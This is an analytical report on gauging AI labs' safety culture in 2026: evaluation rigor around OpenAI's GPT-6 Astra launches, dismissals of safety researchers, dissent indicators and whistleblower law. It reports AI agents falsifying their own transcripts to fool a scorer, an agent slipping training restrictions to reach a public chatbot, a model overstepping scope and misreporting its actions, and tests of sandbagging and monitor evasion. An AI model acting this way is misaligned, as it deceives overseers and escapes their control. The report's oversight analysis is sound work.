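Nobody appears to have been hurt in any of the 2026 incidents, so most of these categories don't apply. The deception category might, because METR found that some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts to fool an automated scorer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified records, so a regulator could argue that the exception for tests doesn't apply. It would be harder to show that the falsification materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, since the examples METR saw were small trials.

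The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized annual summaries of the reports from 2027. These may supply some of the missing data on serious incidents, but they will contain few near misses. The 15-day limit also starts only when a developer discovers an incident. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have missed the limit in the Medicare case, because it emailed Services Australia 29 days after recording the incident internally. Anthropic could have met the limit for its January breach, even though it took about seven months to find the breach.

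## Model launches on short schedules: signs of evaluation rigor

Safety work before a launch has to compete with a deadline. Constantin quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". Outsiders can check part of his claim without asking staff, because launches have public dates and documents. The main document is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

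### Launches in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the tests, though it was not the best way to do them.

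The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also criticized the company for testing earlier checkpoints instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. An auditor with access to the lab's records could check both claims.

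Some models came out before their system cards. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. It said it had tested the model but had not published a card at launch because the release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 without a card that July. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI had earlier taken 87 days to publish a card for GPT-4o.

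A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it prevents anyone outside the company from examining the results before the public starts using the model. OpenAI has improved on this by publishing the GPT-5.6 card early enough for the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to review it, in *GPT-5.6*, before the general release.

### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day the rollout began. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its preparedness framework. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers got access that day, while other paying customers had to wait. OpenAI had paused some model development for two weeks that summer, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said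 the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it wasn't confident enough in safety.

OpenAI did slow down within the month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20 an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts allows 30 minutes, so if it applied here, responders were about two hours late. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions.

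This second pause is better evidence of caution than the summer one because it followed an event that apparently did no serious harm. A pause is easier to judge when a lab publishes its start and end dates and the condition for resuming. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes this pause as brief and says that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off its models' internet access. Outsiders therefore know of a fix but can't calculate how long the pause lasted.

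On September 28 the press reported that OpenAI had also scrapped the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which made it more useful but may have made it harder to keep within limits.

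OpenAI had accepted a similar problem before. It released GPT-5.6 even though the model's card reported a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The company may have raised its standard after the Hugging Face intrusion, or GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1's test scores.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's summary, which describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model acts as people intend). But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for scrapping GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2, but an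 auditor should check whether OpenAI held both models to the same written standard.

The release came two days before Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its model's scores and costs with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi noted that Google released two models around the same time. Clustered launches like these are a good reason to look for schedule pressure, though they don't prove that anyone cut a test short.

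### Seven indicators of rigor

Outsiders can partly assess the following indicators from system cards and press reports, but an auditor would need the lab's internal records to assess them fully.

| Indicator | Where the data come from | Innocent explanation for a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the final checkpoint and release | Training and release logs | The lab spent weeks testing a nearly identical earlier checkpoint |
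| Whether the tested checkpoint is the released one | Checkpoint identifiers in the test and release records | Later changes were small, and the lab repeated the most important tests |
| Share of planned evaluations completed | A dated test plan, compared with the results | The lab assumed the worst result and added the safeguards anyway |
| Effort spent drawing out capabilities | Staff hours, computing time, number of attempts | The model crossed the risk threshold early, so more effort would not have changed the decision |
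| Outside evaluators' time and access | Contracts, access logs, the evaluators' own reports | They had already tested earlier versions, or wanted to run only one narrow test |
| Deviations from the written plan | Dated versions of the plan, with approvals | Staff found a flaw in a test and replaced it |
| Launches delayed or stopped by a result | Launch calendar and decision records | The lab fixed the problems during training |

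The first indicator needs a definition of release, because Astra's rollout was staged and employees use models before customers do. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began requiring its Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents. An Anthropic spokesperson explained the need for such checks in IBTimes UK's 2026 report on staff warnings about unreleased models: "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab should therefore record the days to first internal use as well as to first outside use.

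A lab can also test the right checkpoint with the wrong settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but does more computation in parallel, and the website 4o4-ai quotes OpenAI as generally treating GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version. That is reasonable for everyday refusals but riskier for dangerous capabilities, because the extra computation may enable a model to finish a difficult attack. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting to reflect most use, and ran capability tests at the highest. Both choices make sense, but an auditor should note the setting next to each result.

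An unfinished test is less worrying if the lab assumes the model would have failed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes something close to this. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. An assessor should count such cases separately from tests that a lab dropped without a compensating measure.

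The share of evaluations completed also doesn't show which ones are missing. A lab that finishes 38 of 40 planned tests scores 95%, but the other two could be its only tests of whether an agent can evade monitoring. When the lab plans its evaluations, it should mark the tests that must be finished before a launch, and it should report those separately.

### Applying the list to two system cards

The table below applies the indicators to OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o, from August 2024, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. It covers the main text of the Astra card but not the appendices OpenAI added later. The outside evaluators include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

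| Indicator | GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Days between final checkpoint and release | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tested checkpoint is the released one | Outside testers used several versions, and OpenAI ran a final round of tests before launch | Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" |
| Share of planned evaluations completed | Not stated | Not stated, but UK AISI could not complete one group of tests |
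| Effort spent drawing out capabilities | Prompting and some custom training, no total | A version trained not to refuse, up to 64 subagents, a browser test of about 41 hours, no total |
| Outside evaluators' time and access | More than 100 testers between March and June, no number of days for METR or Apollo | Three days for Apollo, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning, no number of days for most others |
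| Deviations from the written plan | Not stated | OpenAI explains why it replaced several tests, but gives no dated plan |
| Launches delayed or stopped | Not stated | OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards |

The GPT-4o entry on outside testers shows that testing dates can be a misleading indicator of rigor. In May, OpenAI launched only the model's text and image features and held back the new voice mode. Testing continued until late June, more than a month after the launch, but much of the later testing concerned voice mode.

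The Astra card is much more informative about the limits of outside testing. Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and the model often recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that opinion. Apollo also had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

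UK AISI did not finish testing how Astra might evade monitors while acting as an agent. This gap was important because OpenAI's own tests had found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. UK AISI's shorter tests were consistent with this. It estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with about four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did run its own agentic tests of monitor evasion, but nobody outside the company had confirmed the results.

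Independent confirmation matters because outsiders don't always agree with the lab. According to Zvi, OpenAI's own biology tests suggested that GPT-6.2 was little better than GPT-6 Astra, whereas the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements.

Readers can't calculate the number of days, the share of evaluations completed or the number of deviations from either card, because all three depend on dated records that labs don't normally publish. Without a dated plan, it is also hard to judge changes to the tests. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three new biology tests and set their pass marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It says it began working on replacements before it started testing Astra, but it doesn't say whether it set the pass marks before it saw Astra's scores.

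A lab could prove that it set its pass marks before testing without making the tests public. It would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test plan, a short code computed from the document. An auditor could later check the plan against the fingerprint, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the plan. This would expose any pass mark the lab changed after a bad result, though it would not stop a lab from writing an easy plan.

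### Does automation make short testing adequate?

OpenAI's 2025 reply, that automated tests need less time, is stronger now. Apollo ran one scenario 10,000 times within its three days and found that Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. A team limited to 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. A few days of automated testing can therefore find rare behavior that weeks of testing by hand would probably miss.

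More runs don't help much if the model behaves differently in tests. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Ten thousand runs give a precise rate of misbehavior under those conditions, but the rate in ordinary use could be higher. Deliberate underperformance is an even harder problem. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, and concluded that the company would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if it ever tried this covertly.

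Some tests are also slow because each step depends on the one before. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without their help. Astra took 29 hours to build its first working attack, on a version that turned out to lack some security protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. A one-day test would have ended before Astra had a working attack, and the team might have underestimated the model.

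People still have to check the tests, because automated testing runs a faulty test as quickly as a sound one. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early checkpoints inferred that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by analyzing the transcripts. It also found a configuration error in its health tests and corrected the published scores 19 days after launch. Neither error seems to have affected the decision to release Astra.

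Total computing time doesn't show how long testing lasted, either. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. On 10,000 of those chips, the same work would take 20 hours.

An auditor should ask how long expert review took, separately from the test runs. Suppose a test program used to take 30 days, 20 for running tests and 10 for experts to study the results. If automation makes the runs ten times faster, the program takes 12 days (2 + 10). A lab that finishes in five days has also cut the expert review, unless it hired more reviewers or automated some of their work too.

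### Interpreting a canceled launch

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 is mixed evidence of rigorous evaluation. The company gave up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic, which suggests a poor result could change a commercial decision. But the news came only days before October, when the release was due, so OpenAI may have discovered the problem late.

The time between the first bad result and the decision, and between the decision and the planned launch, would help separate these explanations. If testers saw the problem in mid-September and executives canceled within days, the process worked well, but if testers had been reporting it since August, the same decision looks much worse. An auditor should also ask whether GPT-6.1 passed the alignment tests that OpenAI requires before internal use. If it did, those tests missed a problem that later ones caught.

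Judging labs only by how many launches they cancel would reward them for building models with serious problems. It would also take a long time to be informative. If a lab has canceled none of its last ten launches, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true cancellation rate is still 26%.

A better measure is the share of serious bad results that led to a delay, a cancellation or a tested fix. Suppose five of a lab's 12 launches in two years had a test result below its written standard, and the lab delayed the launch or fixed the problem in four of those cases. Its score is 80%, and the auditor can read the file on the fifth. A lab with no bad results would get no score rather than a zero, but the auditor should check whether its tests were too easy.

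This measure would also test the companies' statements about themselves. According to IBTimes UK, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

### Survey questions about schedule pressure

The Baker Panel asked refinery workers whether operational pressures led to cutting corners on process safety. People at an AI lab may disagree about what counts as cutting a corner, so these untested versions of the question ask about specific events.

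- **"Before our last launch, did your team finish every safety test it had planned?"** The answers should be "yes", "no, and the people who approved the launch knew", "no, and they did not know" and "I don't know". A team with an undemanding plan can truthfully answer yes, so an assessor should read the plan as well.
- **"The last time your team needed more time to test a model, how much of it did you get?"** The options are all, some, none and "we did not ask". The last option is important because people who expect a refusal often don't ask, and the lab's records would then show no refused requests.
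- **"On our last launch, the date stayed the same even though safety tests were running late."** Agreement is usually a bad sign, but the team may have caught up by working longer hours or adding staff. The launch calendar shows whether the date moved, and the test logs show whether the tests finished first.

A lab should ask these questions within a couple of weeks of each launch, while people still remember the details, and compare launches that had different amounts of testing time. Suppose 90% of 50 respondents say they finished every planned test after a launch with 30 days of testing, and 60% of another 50 say the same after a launch with seven days. The 30-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 46 points. The true uncertainty is larger because people on the same team are describing the same tests, so their answers are not independent.

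## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers: measuring the response to dissent

Staff who are deciding whether to object to a launch will look at what happened to the last person who objected. At OpenAI, the most prominent recent examples are Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had publicly voiced alarm about AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates their dismissal to October 1, 2026. The researchers say they were dismissed for putting safety first. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that raising concerns played no part. A company's records can show how it usually treats dissent, which one disputed case can't. Nuclear regulators and NASA have worked on the same measurement problem for decades.

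### What is known about the dismissals

All three wanted AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, because monitors rely on it to catch misbehavior. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI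 called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied on X that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says that OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

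OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says the three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself a problem.

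Neither side seems to dispute that the Signal chats took place, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that Wang had access to the inbox. The public doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, which rules they broke, or how OpenAI has treated other people who did the same. OpenAI later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but gave no details.

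Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked on October 29 what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of November 13.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end outside audits. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research. The pilot is some evidence against that fear, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

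### How quickly a survey answer can age

On September 11, 20 days before he lost his job, Korbak wrote on X, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does." He added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff that day, he would presumably have given it a high score for openness to criticism.

His answer would not necessarily have been wrong. OpenAI let all three researchers publish alarming posts for weeks, including one by Balesni that put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, which is real evidence of tolerance. But freedom to post an opinion differs from freedom to discuss the company's work with an outside auditor, and the reasons that Korbak and Balesni say they heard concerned only the second. A survey should therefore ask about them separately.

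A lab can also survey a random twelfth of its staff each month instead of relying on one annual survey, so that it always has recent answers from before an unexpected event. A company of 5,000 people with a 60% response rate would get 250 answers a month. If the share who feel free to talk to outside evaluators falls from 80% in September to 65% in October, the 15-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 23 points. A survey every January could miss the drop or detect it too late to link it to the dismissals.

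### Why one case can't establish retaliation

It looks suspicious that all three were outspoken. If a tenth of OpenAI's staff were that outspoken, the chance that three people chosen at random would all be outspoken would be 1 in 1,000.

But a leak inquiry doesn't start with a random sample. If OpenAI began with employees who talked to outside safety researchers, and 80% of those employees were outspoken, the chance rises to 51%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on whom the company investigated and why. Many engineers who never post about safety presumably knew about Astra's design too. If investigators asked only the critics to unlock their phones, the inquiry could have been biased before anyone looked for a violation.

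Even a proven violation wouldn't rule out retaliation, because a manager can ignore a rule for years and then enforce it against a critic. The best comparison is between the three researchers and people who handled information in a similar way but had not criticized the company. The Journal reports that investigators also called in other people, some of whom may fit that description. An assessor with access to the file could check how many were called in, what each had done and who kept their job.

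OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. With the three in this case, that makes five dismissed researchers with a background in safety work in two and a half years. Five would be alarming if OpenAI dismissed only six people for mishandling information in that time, but unremarkable if it dismissed 50. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the total.

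### How the nuclear regulator looks for fear

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", where staff can take concerns to their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation, and managers review the concerns promptly and report back. The NRC has no single score for this and combines several kinds of evidence.

The NRC counts the allegations it receives about each site and looks more closely at sites with unusually many. In the nuclear survey described earlier, sites with weaker safety cultures had more allegations a year later. The NRC also tracks the substantiation rate, the share of allegations that turn out to be at least partly correct. During routine inspections of how a plant finds and fixes problems, inspectors ask staff whether they would hesitate to raise a concern.

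The number of allegations and the substantiation rate need to be read together. If allegations fall from 20 to eight in a year and the substantiation rate rises from 30% to 75%, the number of substantiated allegations is still six. Staff may have stopped complaining about trivial things, or they may now speak up only when they can prove their case, in which case the plant has lost its earliest and least certain warnings.

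The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can send a company a chilling-effect letter when it believes that people at a plant may be afraid to speak up, without first proving retaliation. The letter asks what the company will do about the problem. The NRC sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority in March 2016 about operators at the Watts Bar plant. It went further in 1996, when all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut were shut down, and ordered the plant's owner to hire an independent organization to oversee how the owner handled employees' concerns.

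Measuring fear separately from retaliation would be useful in OpenAI's case, because staff don't know the company's reasons for the dismissals and may be afraid even if those reasons were excellent. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI could check his claim with an independent survey without reopening the dispute over what he did.

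No regulator sends chilling-effect letters to AI labs, but a board's safety committee could adopt a similar rule. Whenever the lab dismissed someone who had raised a safety concern in the past year, an outside review would examine whether colleagues were still willing to speak up. The review should start automatically, so that it doesn't imply anyone has done something wrong.

### NASA's formal dissent process

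The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting the decision and never sent it.

NASA later gave its staff a formal way to dissent. People who disagree with a decision can say so and still support it, or they can file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, and the next level of management decides. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, if necessary up to the head of the agency.

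Two senior officials objected to a shuttle launch in 2006. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, opposed launching *Discovery* because foam might again break off. Michael Griffin, who led the agency, overruled them. They put their objections on record but didn't take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely. If NASA had counted only objections that changed a decision, this one would have looked like a failure, although the person in charge had heard the argument and answered it. (The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, either.)

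A written exchange like this might have helped at OpenAI. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Under a process like NASA's, the executives would have had to write down whether they agreed that the monitoring was inadequate, the employees could have appealed, and an auditor could now read what each side knew at the time.

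### Four indicators of how a lab treats dissent

An AI lab could calculate the four indicators below from its own records. They are illustrations, and no lab appears to have tested them.

| Indicator | Calculation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a reasoned answer | Share of written concerns that get a written answer to their main argument within 30 days | Managers may answer quickly and badly |
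| Share of concerns that changed a decision | Concerns that led to a different test, safeguard, policy or launch date, divided by all concerns | Some concerns are mistaken, and managers may accept only cheap changes |
| Later careers of people who objected | Pay, promotions, dismissals and resignations over two years, compared with matched colleagues | People who object may differ from their colleagues in ways that nobody recorded |
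| Use of channels after a visible dismissal | Concerns per month before and after, with named and anonymous reports counted separately | There may be less to report |

For the first indicator, someone outside the team should judge whether an answer is reasoned. "We have considered your concern" gives no reason, and "We have to ship on time" gives one that doesn't address whether the monitoring works. In a good answer, the decision-maker says which part of the argument they accept and what evidence would change the decision.

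The share of concerns that changed a decision is much more informative if independent reviewers first judge which concerns were sound, without knowing what the lab decided. Suppose labs A and B each received 40 concerns and acted on 14 (35%), and reviewers judged 16 of the 40 sound at each lab. Lab A acted on 12 of the 16 sound concerns and two of the other 24, so it can tell good objections from bad ones. Lab B acted on five of the 16 and nine of the 24, which suggests that its decisions depend on something else, such as who objected or how much the change would cost.

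To compare careers, the lab would match each objector with colleagues who had the same job level, similar work, a similar start date and the same performance rating. It should use the last rating from before the first objection, because a later one may reflect a manager's annoyance. The pay comparison should include share grants, which can be worth far more than salary. The lab should count dismissals and resignations separately, since people worried about safety may leave by choice, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

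Small numbers severely limit this comparison. If three of ten objectors leave within a year, compared with three of their 30 matched colleagues, the objectors' exit rate is three times as high (30% against 10%), but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the exit rate from 10% to 20%, a lab would need about 200 objectors and 200 matched colleagues. Few labs will have that many people who raised a serious objection in writing, so an outside body would have to pool data from several labs over several years, and the pooled result would reveal little about any one lab.

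The fourth indicator gives results sooner. If staff raised 24 concerns in the three months before a visible dismissal and 12 in the three months after, a drop that large would have only about a 3% chance of occurring if the underlying reporting rate had not changed. However, OpenAI had halted much of the work with its most powerful models days before the dismissals, so its staff would probably have had fewer problems to report anyway. Separating named from anonymous reports helps distinguish fear from a shortage of problems. If named reports fell from 18 to 5 while anonymous reports rose from 6 to 7, fear would be the better explanation.

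Staff may keep quiet because they don't know what they are allowed to do, as well as out of fear. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the three researchers' request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A lab can measure this uncertainty by giving staff five short cases, such as sending an evaluator an approved document through an unapproved app, and asking whether each is allowed. If staff split evenly on a case, the rule is unclear, even if the lawyers who wrote it think it is clear. The lab could give managers the same cases, since a manager who doesn't know the rule may approve something that later gets an employee dismissed.

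### Whistleblower protection

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many AI risks aren't illegal. They add that retaliation is very hard to prove, and give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

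California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law, as well as violations of SB 53 itself. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem.

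That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so this protection probably would not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR. It might have covered warnings he gave his managers, if the warnings described a specific enough danger. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor may not qualify.

SB 53 also helps employees prove retaliation. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court would therefore make much the same comparison as an assessor, between how the company treated the dismissed employee and how it treats people who break the same rule without having raised a concern.

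The law also produces some data. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. The monthly updates could be used for the first indicator, though "we are still looking into it" may satisfy the law without being a reasoned answer. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymized annual totals of the whistleblower reports the office receives, but these totals will be as ambiguous as any other count of voluntary reports.

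There is no equivalent federal law yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would cover current and former employees and contractors at AI companies, a wider group than under SB 53. They could report security flaws, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026).

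Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a broader House draft from June 2026 that includes whistleblower protections but would override state regulation of AI development for three years. Whether it would affect SB 53's protections depends on the final wording.

### When staff object together

Collective dissent partly solves the problem of small numbers. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang later put the total at 1,386 and guessed this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

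The percentage doesn't show how many people agreed with the letter, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen it or been afraid to sign. It also doesn't measure any one lab's safety culture, because an engineer can think her own company is careful and still want the whole industry to slow down.

But there are enough signatories to compare their careers with those of their colleagues. If 13% of the 1,386 left their companies within a year, compared with 10% of an equal number of matched colleagues, the three-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points. An outside body could make this comparison with the companies' cooperation. However, signing with a thousand others carries less personal risk than objecting alone to a manager's launch plan, so a lab might still punish people who object alone even if the signatories did just as well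 as their colleagues.

It is hard to tell whether the letter changed any decisions. Two months later, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the idea of pacing, but by then Coxon's resignation had attracted enormous attention. An assessor would need internal documents from before the resignation to separate its influence from the letter's.

Some staff spoke anonymously. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK, the sources said that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the systems had become difficult or at times impossible to control. Some insiders argued that new training should stop, and employees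 feared that executives would put profits first.

A few dozen sources can't show how common these views are. But the claims about the models concern particular tests, so an assessor with access to the test records could check them without knowing who the sources were.

The report also raises the question of whether the sources had first gone to their managers. A survey could ask staff who have taken a concern outside the company whether they raised it internally first and what answer they got. If most never raised it internally, staff either distrust the internal channels or do not know about them. If most did and received no reasoned answer, managers are not responding.

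## Outside evaluators inside the labs: interviews, observation and records

An outside evaluator could check what staff say about a lab by interviewing people, sitting in on meetings and reading records. In summer 2026, OpenAI let in three outside researchers to study the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers published the terms of their access, which show how much an evaluator can learn in a short time and how much the lab still controls.

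### Six days at OpenAI

The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. According to METR, they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, two on each of three visits from late July to mid-August. They had planned only the first visit. Platformer noted that OpenAI was not required to let them in.

They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, formally June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, which is probably why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the shorter period.

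The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. None of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff knew or decided, so the resulting 91-page report contains very little evidence about safety culture.

OpenAI looked into some of the excluded subjects itself. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes its inquiry into why the safeguards failed and says it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. These are real checks, but OpenAI chose who carried them out.

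The evaluators had more records to read with each visit. They started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. During the first visit, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. It had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the evaluators already had, and coverage rose to just over 90%. The evaluators learned only then that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own records.

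A report written after the first visit would therefore have missed one of the main findings, even if everyone at OpenAI had answered honestly. The evaluators had said in earlier drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI deserves credit for responding by inviting them back. A culture assessor given a folder of "relevant" emails should expect the same problem, and should ask how the lab chose them and what share of the total they represent.

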